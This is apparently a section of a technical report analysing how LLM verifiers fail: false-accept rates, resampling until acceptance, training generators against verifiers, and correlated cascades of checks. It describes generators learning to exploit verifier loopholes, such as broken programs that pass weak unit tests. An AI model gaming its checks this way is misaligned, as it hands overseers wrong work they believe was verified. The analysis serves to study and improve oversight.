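Most verifiers avoid this problem. Those in the studies by Lu and Jin read each answer in a fresh context, as text from someone else, which is the easier of Tsui's two conditions. Yet Jin's verifiers still favoured their own errors, so a fresh context alone does not prevent this bias.

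Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors to the models as someone else's, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The planted errors were much easier to catch. An α measured on planted errors can therefore be far lower than the α for a generator's own mistakes.

### Why overall verifier error moves with the base error rate

A verifier's overall error rate, which is one minus its accuracy, is a poor substitute for α. It combines both kinds of mistake in proportions that the generator sets:

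overall verifier error = *e*α + (1 − *e*)(1 − β)

Jin and colleagues had each of their six models judge its own answers on five sets of medical questions. Across the 30 combinations of model and data set, the verifiers accepted an average of 71% of incorrect answers. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times as high for incorrect answers as for correct ones (an adjusted odds ratio), but the gap in probabilities is much smaller. The paper's table of average results implies that the verifiers accepted about 73% of incorrect answers and rejected about 16% of correct ones, so a mistake was between four and five times as likely on an incorrect answer.

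If α stays at 71% and the false-rejection rate stays at 16%, the verifier's overall error is 27% on a generator that is wrong 20% of the time and 60% on one that is wrong 80% of the time. The verifier looks more than twice as bad on the second generator, even though its two rates are the same.

This helps explain a weak result in the paper. Across the 30 combinations, a 10-point rise in overall verifier error was associated with a rise of only 3.3 points in α, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.116). Some combinations have a high overall error because the generator was often wrong. With only 30 data points, the result doesn't show that overall error and α are unrelated.

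The base error rate also makes one of the paper's significant results harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues define "bias" as false acceptances minus false rejections, divided by all outputs, and they found that it rose by 12.3 points for every 10-point rise in overall error. But bias equals *e*α − (1 − *e*)(1 − β), so it depends on *e*. If α and β were the same in all 30 combinations and only *e* varied, bias would still rise by about 16 points for every 10. The slope is therefore weak evidence that less accurate verifiers have a stronger tendency to accept. They also found that α exceeded the false-rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations, which is a sounder result because neither rate depends on how many answers were wrong.

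Jin and colleagues also propose a remedy, MirageCheck. The model produces a rival answer, turns the disagreement into a specific question about the image, and answers that question without seeing either of the original answers. It then keeps its original acceptance only if the observation supports the first answer. This cut the average α from 73% to 40%. But the averages also imply that false rejections rose from 16% to 38%, so the likelihood ratio rose only from about 1.15 to 1.57. Since about 59% of all the answers were wrong, close to half of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

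### Training the generator against the verifier

In the examples so far, the mix of errors changed for reasons unrelated to the verifier. But when a developer trains a generator to get its outputs accepted, the verifier determines which errors remain.

In the simplest case, the developer keeps the accepted outputs, and the generator learns to reproduce them in the same proportions. The old generator in the first table of this section had 8 surface errors and 12 coherent errors accepted. After one round of training, coherent errors therefore make up 60% of its mistakes, up from 20%, and α doubles. With β at 90% and the verifier unchanged, further rounds give:

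| Rounds of training | Base error rate | Coherent share of errors | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.61% | 90% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 0.19% | 98% | 29.5% |

Each round raises α by the variance of the false-accept rates for the different kinds of error, weighted by each kind's share of the errors, divided by the current α. In the first round, the variance is 0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 20² = 100, so α rises by 100 / 10 = 10 points. α stops rising only when all the remaining errors are equally likely to get past the verifier.

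The generator still improves in this example, because the verifier accepts correct outputs more often than either kind of error. But it improves less than it would with a fixed α. If α stayed at 10%, the base error rate after three rounds would be 0.034%, less than a fifth of the figure in the table.

Training can make the generator worse if the verifier accepts some kind of error more often than it accepts correct outputs. Suppose a loophole in a test suite lets one type of broken program pass every time, while correct programs pass 90% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the ratio of these broken programs to correct ones by 1/0.9. If the ratio starts at one in a million, the broken programs outnumber the correct ones after about 130 rounds. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that rate will think the generator is improving.

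In real training, however, a generator may learn the underlying skill and stop making a whole class of errors, or it may start making errors it never made before.

Jin and colleagues tested a milder form of the same pressure by keeping the generator's weights fixed and having it revise its answers over five turns using the verifier's feedback. Depending on the data set, 67–96% of the answers that started wrong ended wrong and accepted, and the revisions corrected only 1.5–5.9% of them. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. When MirageCheck supplied the feedback, accuracy stayed at 41.3%, so the better verifier prevented the drop but barely improved accuracy.

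A developer who has trained a generator against a verifier therefore can't rely on the α measured before training. To estimate it again, the developer needs wrong outputs from the trained generator, with reference labels from a source not used in training.

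## Sampling again until an output is accepted

The same verdicts can also be used in a way that takes less compute than training. When the verifier rejects an output, the system can ask the unchanged generator for another and return the first that passes. Programming agents often do this with unit tests. Researchers call the method resampling or rejection sampling. It appeals partly because people hope that a weak generator with enough attempts can match a strong one.

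The number of attempts has no effect on the accepted-error rate for a single task, but more attempts usually raise the rate across a mixed set of tasks.

### One task, any number of draws

Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time on a hard task, and the verifier has an α of 20% and a β of 100%. Each draw has three possible results: a correct output that passes (10%), an incorrect output that passes (18%), or a rejection (72%). Only a rejection leads to another draw, which has the same three probabilities. The accepted answer therefore has an 18 in 28 chance of being wrong, or 64.3%, whether the system stops at the first draw or the fiftieth.

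The general case works the same way. Write *a* for the task's acceptance rate and *K* for the number of draws allowed. Then:

chance of returning a wrong answer = *e*α × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*K*) / *a*

chance of returning a correct answer = (1 − *e*)β × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*K*) / *a*

The factor that contains *K* is the same in both lines, so it cancels from the accepted-error rate, and the share of the system's answers that are wrong stays the same however many draws are allowed. The chance that the system answers the hard task rises from 28% with one draw to 100% with unlimited draws, so the chance that the task ends in a wrong answer rises from 18% to 64.3%.

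All this assumes the draws are independent. Aletheia, the mathematics agent described earlier, revises a rejected draft instead of starting over, so its *e* and α can change from one attempt to the next.

### Many tasks: the hard ones gain weight

A workload might contain 500 hard tasks and 500 easy tasks on which the generator is right 90% of the time. With the same verifier, 2.2% of the accepted answers to the easy tasks are wrong, compared with 64.3% for the hard ones.

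With one draw per task, the verifier accepts 460 answers to easy tasks, of which 10 (2.2%) are wrong, and 140 answers to hard tasks, of which 90 (64.3%) are wrong. The pooled accepted-error rate is 100 in 600, or 16.7%. With unlimited draws, every task returns an answer, and about 11 of the 500 easy answers and 321 of the 500 hard answers are wrong. The pooled rate rises to 332 in 1,000, or 33.2%, which is the plain average of the easy and hard rates because the two groups are the same size.

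| Draws allowed | Easy tasks answered | Hard tasks answered | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 28% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 99% | 48% | 22.5% |
| 3 | over 99% | 63% | 26.1% |
| 5 | over 99% | 81% | 29.9% |
| 10 | over 99% | 96% | 32.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 33.2% |

The accepted-error rate doubles, although neither the generator nor the verifier has changed. With one draw per task, the pooled rate weights each task by how often its outputs pass, so hard tasks count for little. Resampling until every task returns an answer turns this into a per-task rate, in which hard tasks count as much as easy ones.

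The false-accept rate, α, stays at 20%, so an operator who monitored it would see no change. With unlimited draws, the generator produces about 1,660 incorrect outputs by the time 1,000 answers have been accepted, and the verifier accepts 332 of those incorrect outputs.

The increase is easier to see in the answers that each draw adds. After the first draw, 40 easy tasks and 360 hard ones still have no accepted answer. The second draw adds about 138 answers, of which 48% are wrong. Of those added by the third draw, 62% are wrong. The number of attempts is therefore evidence about whether an answer is correct. A program that passed its tests on the third try deserves more suspicion than one that passed the same tests on the first.

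Real tasks do differ this much. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied a related method that draws *k* answers and keeps the one with the highest verifier score. On MATH-500, average accuracy rose smoothly, which hid that the accuracy curves for individual questions ranged from 0 to 1. Across 185 collections of scored answers, differences between questions accounted for a median of about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer was correct at 64 draws.

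### Resampling programs until they pass their tests

*Inference Scaling FLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether weak models can catch up with strong ones by resampling. It later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. The models wrote programs for the short exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, and the unit tests that come with those exercises served as the verifier. The reference labels came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same exercises. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

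The researchers treated a program as correct if it passed all the extended tests. They excluded tasks on which any such program failed the standard tests, so the verifier never rejected a program treated as correct, and β was 100%. If some of those programs were actually wrong, the true accepted-error rates were higher than the reported ones.

The main result of Stroebl and colleagues is that, even with unlimited draws, a model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct. If a stronger model does better than that on its first attempt, with no check, the weaker model can never match it. The generator in the two-task example is right half the time on one draw and 66.8% of the time with unlimited draws, so it would never match a model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o,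 the strongest model they tested on HumanEval+.

They also examined the effect of penalizing wrong answers. For each task they shuffled the 200 programs 1,000 times and went through them in order, stopping at the first that passed or after *K* attempts. A correct answer scored 1, no answer scored 0, and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points. When that penalty was 4 points, the best *K* was at most 5 for all four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even with no penalty for computation. With a large enough penalty for wrong answers, the best *K* was zero, meaning the model shouldn't attempt the tasks at all.

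The two-task example shows why the optimum is so low. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, another draw is worthwhile only if the fraction of wrong answers among those it adds is below 1 / (1 + *c*). When *c* is 4, the limit is 20%. The first draw adds answers that are wrong 16.7% of the time, for a net gain of 500 − 4 × 100 = 100. The second adds answers that are wrong 48% of the time, for a net loss of about 190.

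The best *K* is less certain than the shape of the curve. Picking it involves comparing every point on the curve, and Sarkar and Baichoo show that error bars calculated separately for each point don't account for this. For 100 questions and 64 values of *K*, a standard design needs 192,000 generated answers to estimate accuracy to within about 3 percentage points at every value of *K* at once, with 95% confidence. Their more efficient design needed 79,133 on one new benchmark run.

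### What the rising "false positive rate" is a share of

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" in two places, and in neither does it mean α.

The researchers report a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on a single draw and its false positive rate. Their plots show the share of accepted programs that are correct, so their false positive rate is the accepted-error rate. It also appears to be averaged per task. Some models had tasks on which no program passed, and the researchers assigned those tasks an accuracy of 1 or 0 among accepted programs to get upper and lower bounds. A pooled rate would not need these values, because a task with no accepted programs adds nothing to the count of accepted programs or the count of wrong ones among them. The per-task average is the right choice for a claim about unlimited draws, since every task eventually counts equally.

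The second use is in the finding that the false positive rate rises with *K*. Stroebl and colleagues call this surprising at first, because each sample is independent of the earlier ones. They explain it by the strongly bimodal distribution of task difficulty. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false positives were more likely on the tasks that remained.

Their appendix contains a model of this process with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of draws correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The verifier rejects 75% of incorrect programs on both kinds of task and at every attempt. This fixes α at 25%, so α can't be what rises. Two other rates do, and both follow from the published values:

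| Attempt | False-accept rate (of incorrect programs) | Wrong program accepted (of tasks still open) | Accepted-error rate (of programs accepted at this attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 18.6% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 21.2% | 58.2% |
| Very late | 25% | 21.8% | 62.6% |

The appendix plots the quantity in the third column. Either of the last two columns can rise because easy tasks leave first, even if the tests don't become more lenient. Real tests are stricter on some tasks than on others. Among equally difficult tasks, those with lenient tests tend to leave early, which would lower α among the remaining tasks.

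In the experiments, the false positive rate rose steeply with *K* for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The changing mix of tasks may explain it. If the generator in the two-task example were right on 50% of draws for the easy tasks instead of 90%, those tasks would leave the pool more slowly. The share of wrong answers among those added by the first, second and third draws would be 32%, 38% and 45%, instead of 17%, 48% and 62%. A gradual rise could therefore mean that a model has few tasks it almost always solves. This could be checked against the published distributions of task difficulty.

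### Do weaker models fool the tests more often?

Stroebl and colleagues conclude that weaker models "tend to generate fragile solutions that exploit the limitations of the unit tests". They speculate that this happens because weaker models understand the tasks less well. If so, α would be higher for weaker models, meaning that their wrong programs would be more likely to pass than those of stronger models. But their evidence is the accepted-error rate, which by Bayes' rule is higher for weaker models even if α is the same for all of them.

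The following calculation is this report's own. It assumes that α is 20% for every model and that the models differ only in how many tasks are easy for them. As before, a model is right on 90% of draws for its easy tasks and 10% for its hard ones.

| Share of tasks that are easy for the model | Correct on one draw | False-accept rate | Accepted-error rate with unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 20% | 51.9% |
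| 50% | 50% | 20% | 33.2% |
| 80% | 74% | 20% | 14.6% |

The weakest model's accepted answers are wrong more than three times as often as the strongest model's, although its wrong answers are no more likely to pass the tests. The accepted-error rate also changes exactly linearly with accuracy, because both are averages over the same two kinds of task. Stroebl and colleagues describe a linear relationship across model families. A constant α and bimodal task difficulty, which they observed, are enough to produce one.

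So the correlation alone doesn't show that weaker models' incorrect programs are more likely to pass the tests. It doesn't rule this out either, since both explanations could be true. The researchers also read ten incorrect programs that had passed the standard tests. One was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but rounded fractions down to whole numbers, and it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. These ten programs illustrate how errors go undetected, but they can't show whether this happens more often with weaker models' errors.

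Separating the two explanations requires the incorrect programs that the standard tests rejected as well as those they accepted. For each model and task, an analyst would take all the programs that fail the extended tests and calculate the share that pass the standard ones. The analyst would then compare the models only on tasks where both wrote incorrect programs, giving each task the same weight for both models. Pooling the tasks would let the weights differ between models again, which matters because the standard tests are much weaker on some tasks than on others. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

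Stroebl and colleagues have published their code samples, so this analysis doesn't require generating new ones. Its result is hard to predict. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models as verifiers and found the opposite pattern, with α higher for stronger generators, but unit tests may behave differently.

The ceiling follows from the accepted-error rate, whatever causes that rate, so a weak model that is stuck below a strong one stays there under either explanation.

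### What verifier gain predicts

Measuring the effect of resampling directly requires running the generator and verifier many times on every task. Lu and colleagues propose forecasting it with verifier gain (precision minus the generator's accuracy), which takes only one round of verification to estimate.

They tested the forecast on all 144 generator-verifier pairings of 12 models. The generator tried each problem until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. If the verifier accepted none, they used the last attempt. Verifier gain correlated with the measured improvement, considerably more strongly with ten attempts than with three. They conclude that verifier gain reliably predicts the benefit of resampling.

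They also make the stronger claim that with unlimited resampling, the accuracy of accepted answers converges to the verifier's precision. This is true for a single problem. For a set of problems, it depends on the definition of precision. The appendix uses Bayes' formula to calculate it from the generator's accuracy and the verifier's true-accept and false-accept rates, all taken over the whole data set. The result is a pooled precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct when each problem is sampled once. With unlimited resampling, accuracy converges instead to the average of each problem's precision.

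In the two-task example, pooled precision is 83.3% and the generator's accuracy is 50%, so verifier gain is 33.3 points. The real improvement is 16.1 points under the ten-attempt procedure and 16.8 with unlimited draws, about half the forecast. The general relation is:

pooled precision − per-task average precision = covariance of acceptance rate and precision across tasks / average acceptance rate

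Verifier gain equals the gain from resampling if every task has the same acceptance rate, or more generally if acceptance rate and precision are uncorrelated across tasks. Usually, the tasks whose outputs are accepted most often also have the highest precision. The correlation is then positive, and verifier gain overstates the gain from resampling.

Lu and colleagues describe verifier gain as a bound on the possible improvement. When the covariance is positive, this is correct, though the bound is loose. The bound can fail when a trick question fools the verifier. Suppose the generator gets one question wrong 90% of the time and the verifier accepts every answer to it. On a second question, the generator is right half the time and the verifier makes no mistakes. One draw is right 30% of the time on average, and pooled precision is 40%, so verifier gain is 10 points. With unlimited draws,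 accuracy is 10% on the first question and 100% on the second, which averages to 55%, an improvement of 25 points.

The correlation in their experiment can't detect either kind of error in the size of the predicted gain. It would be perfect even if resampling delivered exactly half the predicted gain for every pairing of generator and verifier. Verifier gain is therefore better supported as a way to rank pairings than as an estimate of how many points resampling will add. Comparing it with the measured gains in points, within each data set, would show how large the discrepancy is.

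### A stricter cutoff instead of more draws

Drawing more answers to a given task doesn't improve their accuracy, but using a stricter verifier can. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of choosing the best of several answers assume an accurate verifier. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where an imperfect verifier scores each answer to a fixed question and the system resamples until a score reaches a cutoff.

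Plotting β against α for every possible cutoff gives the verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Lenient cutoffs, which accept nearly everything, are at the top right, and strict ones are near the origin. Each point determines the accepted-error rate, through Bayes' formula, and the average number of draws, which is one divided by the acceptance rate.

On the hard task, where the generator is right 10% of the time, the original cutoff gives an α of 20% and a β of 100%, so the system needs 3.6 draws on average and returns a wrong answer 64% of the time. If a stricter cutoff lowers α to 2% and β to 50%, the system needs 14.7 draws on average, but only 26% of its answers are wrong. The share of wrong answers falls because the likelihood ratio rises from 5 to 25.

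How far this can go depends on the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, which is the likelihood ratio at the strictest cutoffs. If the curve starts at the origin with slope *s*, and the generator is right with probability π, then Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches:

*s*π / (*s*π + 1 − π)

For the hard task, a slope of 25 gives 74% accuracy. If the curve is a straight line from the stricter cutoff to the origin, that cutoff has already reached the limit, and tightening it further would require more draws without improving accuracy. A limit of 90% would require a slope of 81. Accuracy reaches 100% only if some cutoff accepts correct answers and no incorrect ones.

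Early results don't reveal this limit. With few draws, performance depends on the top right of the ROC curve, and the slope at the origin can be almost anything. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can perform identically up to any given budget and then diverge, one to perfect accuracy and the other to zero. If the curve is concave, so that each loosening of the cutoff adds answers of which a smaller share are correct, accuracy can't fall as the cutoff tightens. But it may stop improving immediately or climb to 100%.

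The theory also covers "best of N", where the system draws a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the ROC curve bends only one way, resampling until a score passes the cutoff is at least as accurate as best of N for the same average number of draws. The accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as the number of draws grows.

In tests on individual mathematics questions, the predicted accuracies closely matched the simulated ones. But the researchers used the same 1,000 scored answers per question both to estimate the ROC curve and to simulate the resampling. The match therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show that one can predict performance on new questions.

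The proofs apply to one question at a time, so Dorner and colleagues checked the main conclusions on two full data sets, GSM8K and MATH-500. Resampling did better than best of N at small budgets, and the gap closed at larger ones. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter verifier performed alike at first but later diverged, which fits the warning about extrapolation.

### Counting tasks that never pass

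In these full-data-set tests, the system gave up after 25 rejected answers, and the researchers scored the task as wrong. Lu and colleagues instead kept the last rejected attempt, and Stroebl and colleagues gave an unanswered task a reward of zero. How unanswered tasks are scored can affect the reported error rate as much as the verifier does. In the two-task example with a limit of three draws, 26% of the returned answers are wrong, 21% of all tasks end in a wrong answer, and 40% of all tasks end in either a wrong answer or none. A comparison of two resampling systems must therefore treat unanswered tasks the same way in both.

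Developers face a similar choice when they use resampling to collect training data. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given question, reinforcement learning with acceptance as the reward approaches the same distribution of answers as resampling as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero. Across questions, the mix depends on how the developer builds the data set. If the developer draws ten answers to each of the 1,000 tasks in the example and keeps every accepted one, the data set will contain about 6,000 answers, of which 16.7% are wrong and 23% belong to hard tasks. If the developer instead resamples until each task has one accepted answer, half the answers will belong to hard tasks, but 33.2% of all answers will be wrong.

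## Gates in series: later verifiers see only the errors that earlier ones missed

In a cascade, developers send one output through several verifiers, called gates, and release it only if all of them accept. For example, a coding agent's patch might have to pass a type checker, a test suite and a review by a language model.

An incorrect output reaches a later gate only if every earlier gate has accepted it. The errors that reach later gates are therefore a selected group, and those gates can accept a far larger share of them than they would of errors in general.

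### The chain rule

A gate's standalone false-accept rate is the share of all incorrect outputs that it would accept if it saw every one. Its stage-conditional rate is the share it accepts of the incorrect outputs that reach it. By the chain rule of probability, the stage-conditional rates multiply:

false-accept rate of the cascade = α₁ × α₂ (among errors that passed gate 1) × α₃ (among errors that passed gates 1 and 2) × …

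The share of incorrect outputs that pass every gate is exactly the product of the gates' false-acceptance rates when each rate is measured on the incorrect outputs that reach that gate. Multiplying the standalone rates is right only if the gates err independently on incorrect outputs, so that an incorrect output that has passed the earlier gates is as likely as any other incorrect output to pass the next.

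Take 1,000 incorrect outputs and three identical gates. Each gate always accepts 200 of the outputs and accepts each of the other 800 with probability 0.125. The average counts are:

| Gate | Incorrect outputs arriving | Incorrect outputs accepted | Stage-conditional rate | Accepted if gates were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 300 |
| 2 | 300 | 212.5 | 71% | 90 |
| 3 | 212.5 | 201.6 | 95% | 27 |

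The gates all have the same standalone rate, 30%, and only the mix of errors reaching them changes. The 200 outputs that always pass make up a fifth of the errors reaching gate 1, two thirds at gate 2 and 94% at gate 3.

If 1,000 correct outputs also pass every gate, 212.5 of the 1,212.5 outputs accepted after two gates are wrong. That is 17.5%, compared with 8.3% if the gates' errors were independent. After three gates, 16.8% of accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 2.6% under independence.

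The gates' standalone rates don't determine how many errors get through both. If two gates each accept 300 of the 1,000 errors, anywhere from none to 300 could pass both, depending on how much the two sets overlap. No overlap is plausible if one gate checks arithmetic and the other checks citations, so a departure from independence can reduce the number of errors that pass as well as increase it.

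Even if the two gates were independent given correctness, they would often agree. Each would accept 65% of the 2,000 outputs. Both would accept 54.5%, compared with 42% if their verdicts were unrelated, because both pass the correct outputs. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't show that the gates share errors. To check for shared errors, an operator has to compare the verdicts on incorrect outputs separately from those on correct ones.

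### Why a late gate looks safe

With a lower base error rate, the last gate can look like the best one. Keep the 1,000 incorrect outputs but add 9,000 correct ones instead of 1,000:

| After gate | Errors among accepted outputs | Accepted-error rate | Stage-conditional false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 of 9,300 | 3.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 212.5 of 9,212.5 | 2.3% | 71% |
| 3 | 201.6 of 9,201.6 | 2.2% | 95% |

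Gate 3 has the lowest accepted-error rate, but it stops only 11 of the 212.5 errors that reach it. A gate that accepted everything would have an accepted-error rate of 2.3% in the same position. Gate 3's rate is low mostly because of the errors that gate 1 stopped.

The accepted-error rate after gate 3 is still the right number for someone who receives the output. To find out whether gate 3 is worth running, the operator has to compare the rates before and after it, or look at the stage-conditional rate. Neither method shows that gate 3 is a poor verifier, since it is identical to gate 1 and would have stopped 700 errors if it had been placed first.

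### What independence promises

If the gates err independently given whether the output is correct, the one-gate odds formula applies at each gate in turn. Aksu proves that the odds of correctness after an output passes *k* such gates are the original odds multiplied by all *k* likelihood ratios. The number of gates needed then grows only logarithmically as the target error rate shrinks.

In Aksu's earlier example (a generator that is right 55% of the time, a β of 0.8 and an α of 0.2), one gate made 83% of accepted answers correct. Two such gates raise this to 95.1%, and five raise it to 99.92%. In 1,000 attempts, on average about 180 of the 550 correct answers and 0.14 of the 450 incorrect ones pass all five gates. The five gates reject two thirds of the correct answers, which requires extra attempts, but Aksu estimates that majority vote would take about 1,400 samples to reach the same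 target, compared with a few dozen calls for the cascade.

A companion paper, *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), describes software that arranges models and verifiers in this way and tests it by simulation. With a likelihood ratio of 6, two gates raise reliability from 0.55 to 0.978, using 7.4 calls on average, and four gates raise it to 0.999, using 17.3. The results match the formula to within 0.004.

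That match doesn't show whether real gates are independent, because the simulation assumes independence by having verifiers accept each wrong candidate with the same fixed probability. The simulation includes shared errors among the models that vote on answers, which cap reliability near 0.71 in one setting, but not among the gates. Aksu states that the figures come from simulation, not from measurements of a deployed model.

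As a caution about the theory paper's theorem, Aksu also proves that a cascade whose gates all read the same evidence can't decide better than the best possible decision based on that evidence, so extra gates of this kind eventually become redundant. The paper leaves open the intermediate case, where gates share some of their errors.

### When some errors pass more easily than others

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, takes up that open problem. It treats α as a property of each incorrect output instead of a constant of the verifier. One wrong answer might have a 5% chance of passing a gate and another a 90% chance. The gates' verdicts on a given output are independent, but an output that is likely to pass one gate is likely to pass the others.

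An incorrect output with acceptance probability α passes *k* gates with probability α^*k*. The cascade's false-accept rate is the average of α^*k* over all incorrect outputs (the *k*-th moment of α), whereas the independence formula uses the *k*-th power of the average α. In the three-gate example, the false-accept rate after two gates is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125, while the independence formula gives 0.3² = 0.09.

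The average of the powers is at least the power of the average, and it is larger whenever α varies. So, in this model, the independence formula always overstates what a second or later gate contributes. It is correct for the first gate, because a single gate's false-accept rate depends only on the average.

Han measures the variation with a correlation between two verdicts on the same incorrect output:

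ρ = variance of α / (mean α × (1 − mean α))

The correlation ρ is 0 if every error is equally likely to pass, and 1 if each error either always passes or never does. If the gates are identical, the stage-conditional rate of gate 2 is α + ρ(1 − α), where α is now the average. In the three-gate example, ρ is 0.58, so this rate is 0.3 + 0.58 × 0.7, or 71%.

Later gates depend on the whole distribution of α. Han's main numerical case uses a beta distribution, a standard two-parameter family for quantities between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3. Half of the outputs are correct and every correct output passes. The stage-conditional rates below follow from Han's formula:

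| Gates | Stage-conditional rate of the last gate | Accepted-error rate if independent | Accepted-error rate in Han's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 51% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 62% | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 74% | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

An operator who tested one gate and extrapolated to five would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 20. At ten gates the factor is about 3,000.

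In this case the false-accept rate still approaches zero, but slowly. If the gates' errors were independent, each added gate would divide the rate by the same factor. In Han's model, the rate eventually falls as a power of the number of gates, so each added gate reduces it by a smaller factor than the one before. Getting below 0.1% takes six gates if errors are independent and about 65 in Han's model.

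The failure rate stops falling altogether if some errors, which Han calls a blind spot, are certain to pass every gate. If they make up a share *s* of all incorrect outputs, no number of gates can multiply the odds that an output is correct by more than 1/*s*. The blind spot in the three-gate example is 20%, so the limit is a factor of 5, and gate 1 alone provides a factor of 3.3. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, the accepted-error rate can't fall below 200 in 1,200, or 16.7%.

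The results of Aksu's simulation would not hold if even a small share of incorrect answers passed every gate. If that share were 5% and the generator were right 55% of the time, reliability could never exceed 96.1%, which is less than the simulation reports for two gates. Reaching 99.9% would require that no more than about one in 800 incorrect answers passed every gate.

### When another gate does harm

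In the correlated examples so far, correct outputs have passed every gate. Real verifiers reject some correct outputs, and each added gate can reject more of them. A gate lowers the accepted-error rate only if it accepts a larger share of the correct outputs that reach it than of the incorrect ones.

Suppose that each gate in the three-gate example accepts 90% of the correct outputs that reach it. Starting from 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect outputs:

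| Gates | Correct outputs released | Incorrect outputs released | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 300 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 810 | 212.5 | 20.8% |
| 3 | 729 | 201.6 | 21.7% |
| 10 | 349 | 200 | 36.5% |

Gate 3 accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 95% of the incorrect ones, so it raises the share of released outputs that are wrong. After ten gates, the cascade releases about a third of the correct outputs and every error in the blind spot.

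The same thing can happen when β varies between outputs. Han keeps the distribution of α from the previous example and gives β an average of 0.67. The average likelihood ratio is 2.2, so every gate would help if the gates' errors were independent. But the share of accepted outputs that are correct rises from 69.0% after one gate to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. It starts to fall when the stage-conditional acceptance rate becomes higher for incorrect outputs than for correct ones. Gate 5 accepts 75.0% of the correct outputs that reach it and 74.2% of the incorrect ones, while gate 6 accepts 76.5% and 77.7%, respectively.

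According to Han's theorem, the result after many gates depends on the outputs that are almost certain to pass. If correct outputs of this kind are scarce compared with incorrect ones, enough gates will make the cascade worse than having none. The average likelihood ratio guarantees only that the first gate helps.

If 5% of the incorrect answers in Aksu's five-gate example pass every gate, while the average α stays at 0.2 and β at 0.8, the accepted-error rate is 17% after one gate, falls to 7.9% after three and rises to 11% after five. The independence formula predicts 0.08% after five. Testing a single gate would not reveal this difference, because it would give the same α and β whether or not the gates' errors were independent.

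Rejecting correct answers lowers precision even if the system generates a new answer after each rejection. Han suggests that resampling largely removes this harm, because a rejected correct answer then only adds time. But as with a single verifier, the accepted-error rate for a task still depends on β, even though the number of draws cancels out. If the 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect outputs above represent the possible answers to one task, resampling until an answer passes three gates still returns a wrong answer 21.7% of the time.

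### Estimating the correlation from repeated verdicts

One verdict per output isn't enough to measure the correlation. If a verifier accepts 30% of incorrect outputs, each one might have a 30% chance of passing, or 30% of them might be certain to pass. Running the verifier again on the same outputs distinguishes these cases, because it would accept 9% of the incorrect outputs both times in the first case and 30% in the second.

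Han turns this into a procedure. A developer collects the generator's own incorrect outputs, runs the verifier on each at least twice with its usual randomness, and computes:

ρ = (share accepted both times − (share accepted once)²) / (share accepted once × (1 − share accepted once))

Here "share accepted once" means the ordinary single-verdict rate. In the three-gate example, the two shares are 21.25% and 30%, which gives 0.58. Han insists on using the generator's own errors because planted errors may have a different distribution of α.

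In a simulation of 4,000 errors with a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates. A model fitted to eight verdicts per error estimated reliability after five gates at 0.954, compared with a true value of 0.953.

Blind spots are much harder to detect. Han simulated one case in which 10% of errors always pass and another in which those errors pass 97% of the time. As gates are added, reliability approaches 0.91 in the first case and 1 in the second. The two cases produced nearly identical data with five verdicts per error, and telling them apart took 50. A developer can therefore learn from little data that gates share errors, but needs far more to know how well a very deep cascade would work.

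All of these tests use synthetic data, and the accurate reliability forecast comes from data that follow the same beta distribution as the fitted model. The tests show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold. Han says measurements on real generator-verifier pairs are still in progress. Han also misreads Tsui's 64.5% blind spot as the share of a model's errors that survive self-checking.

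### Measured overlap between verifiers

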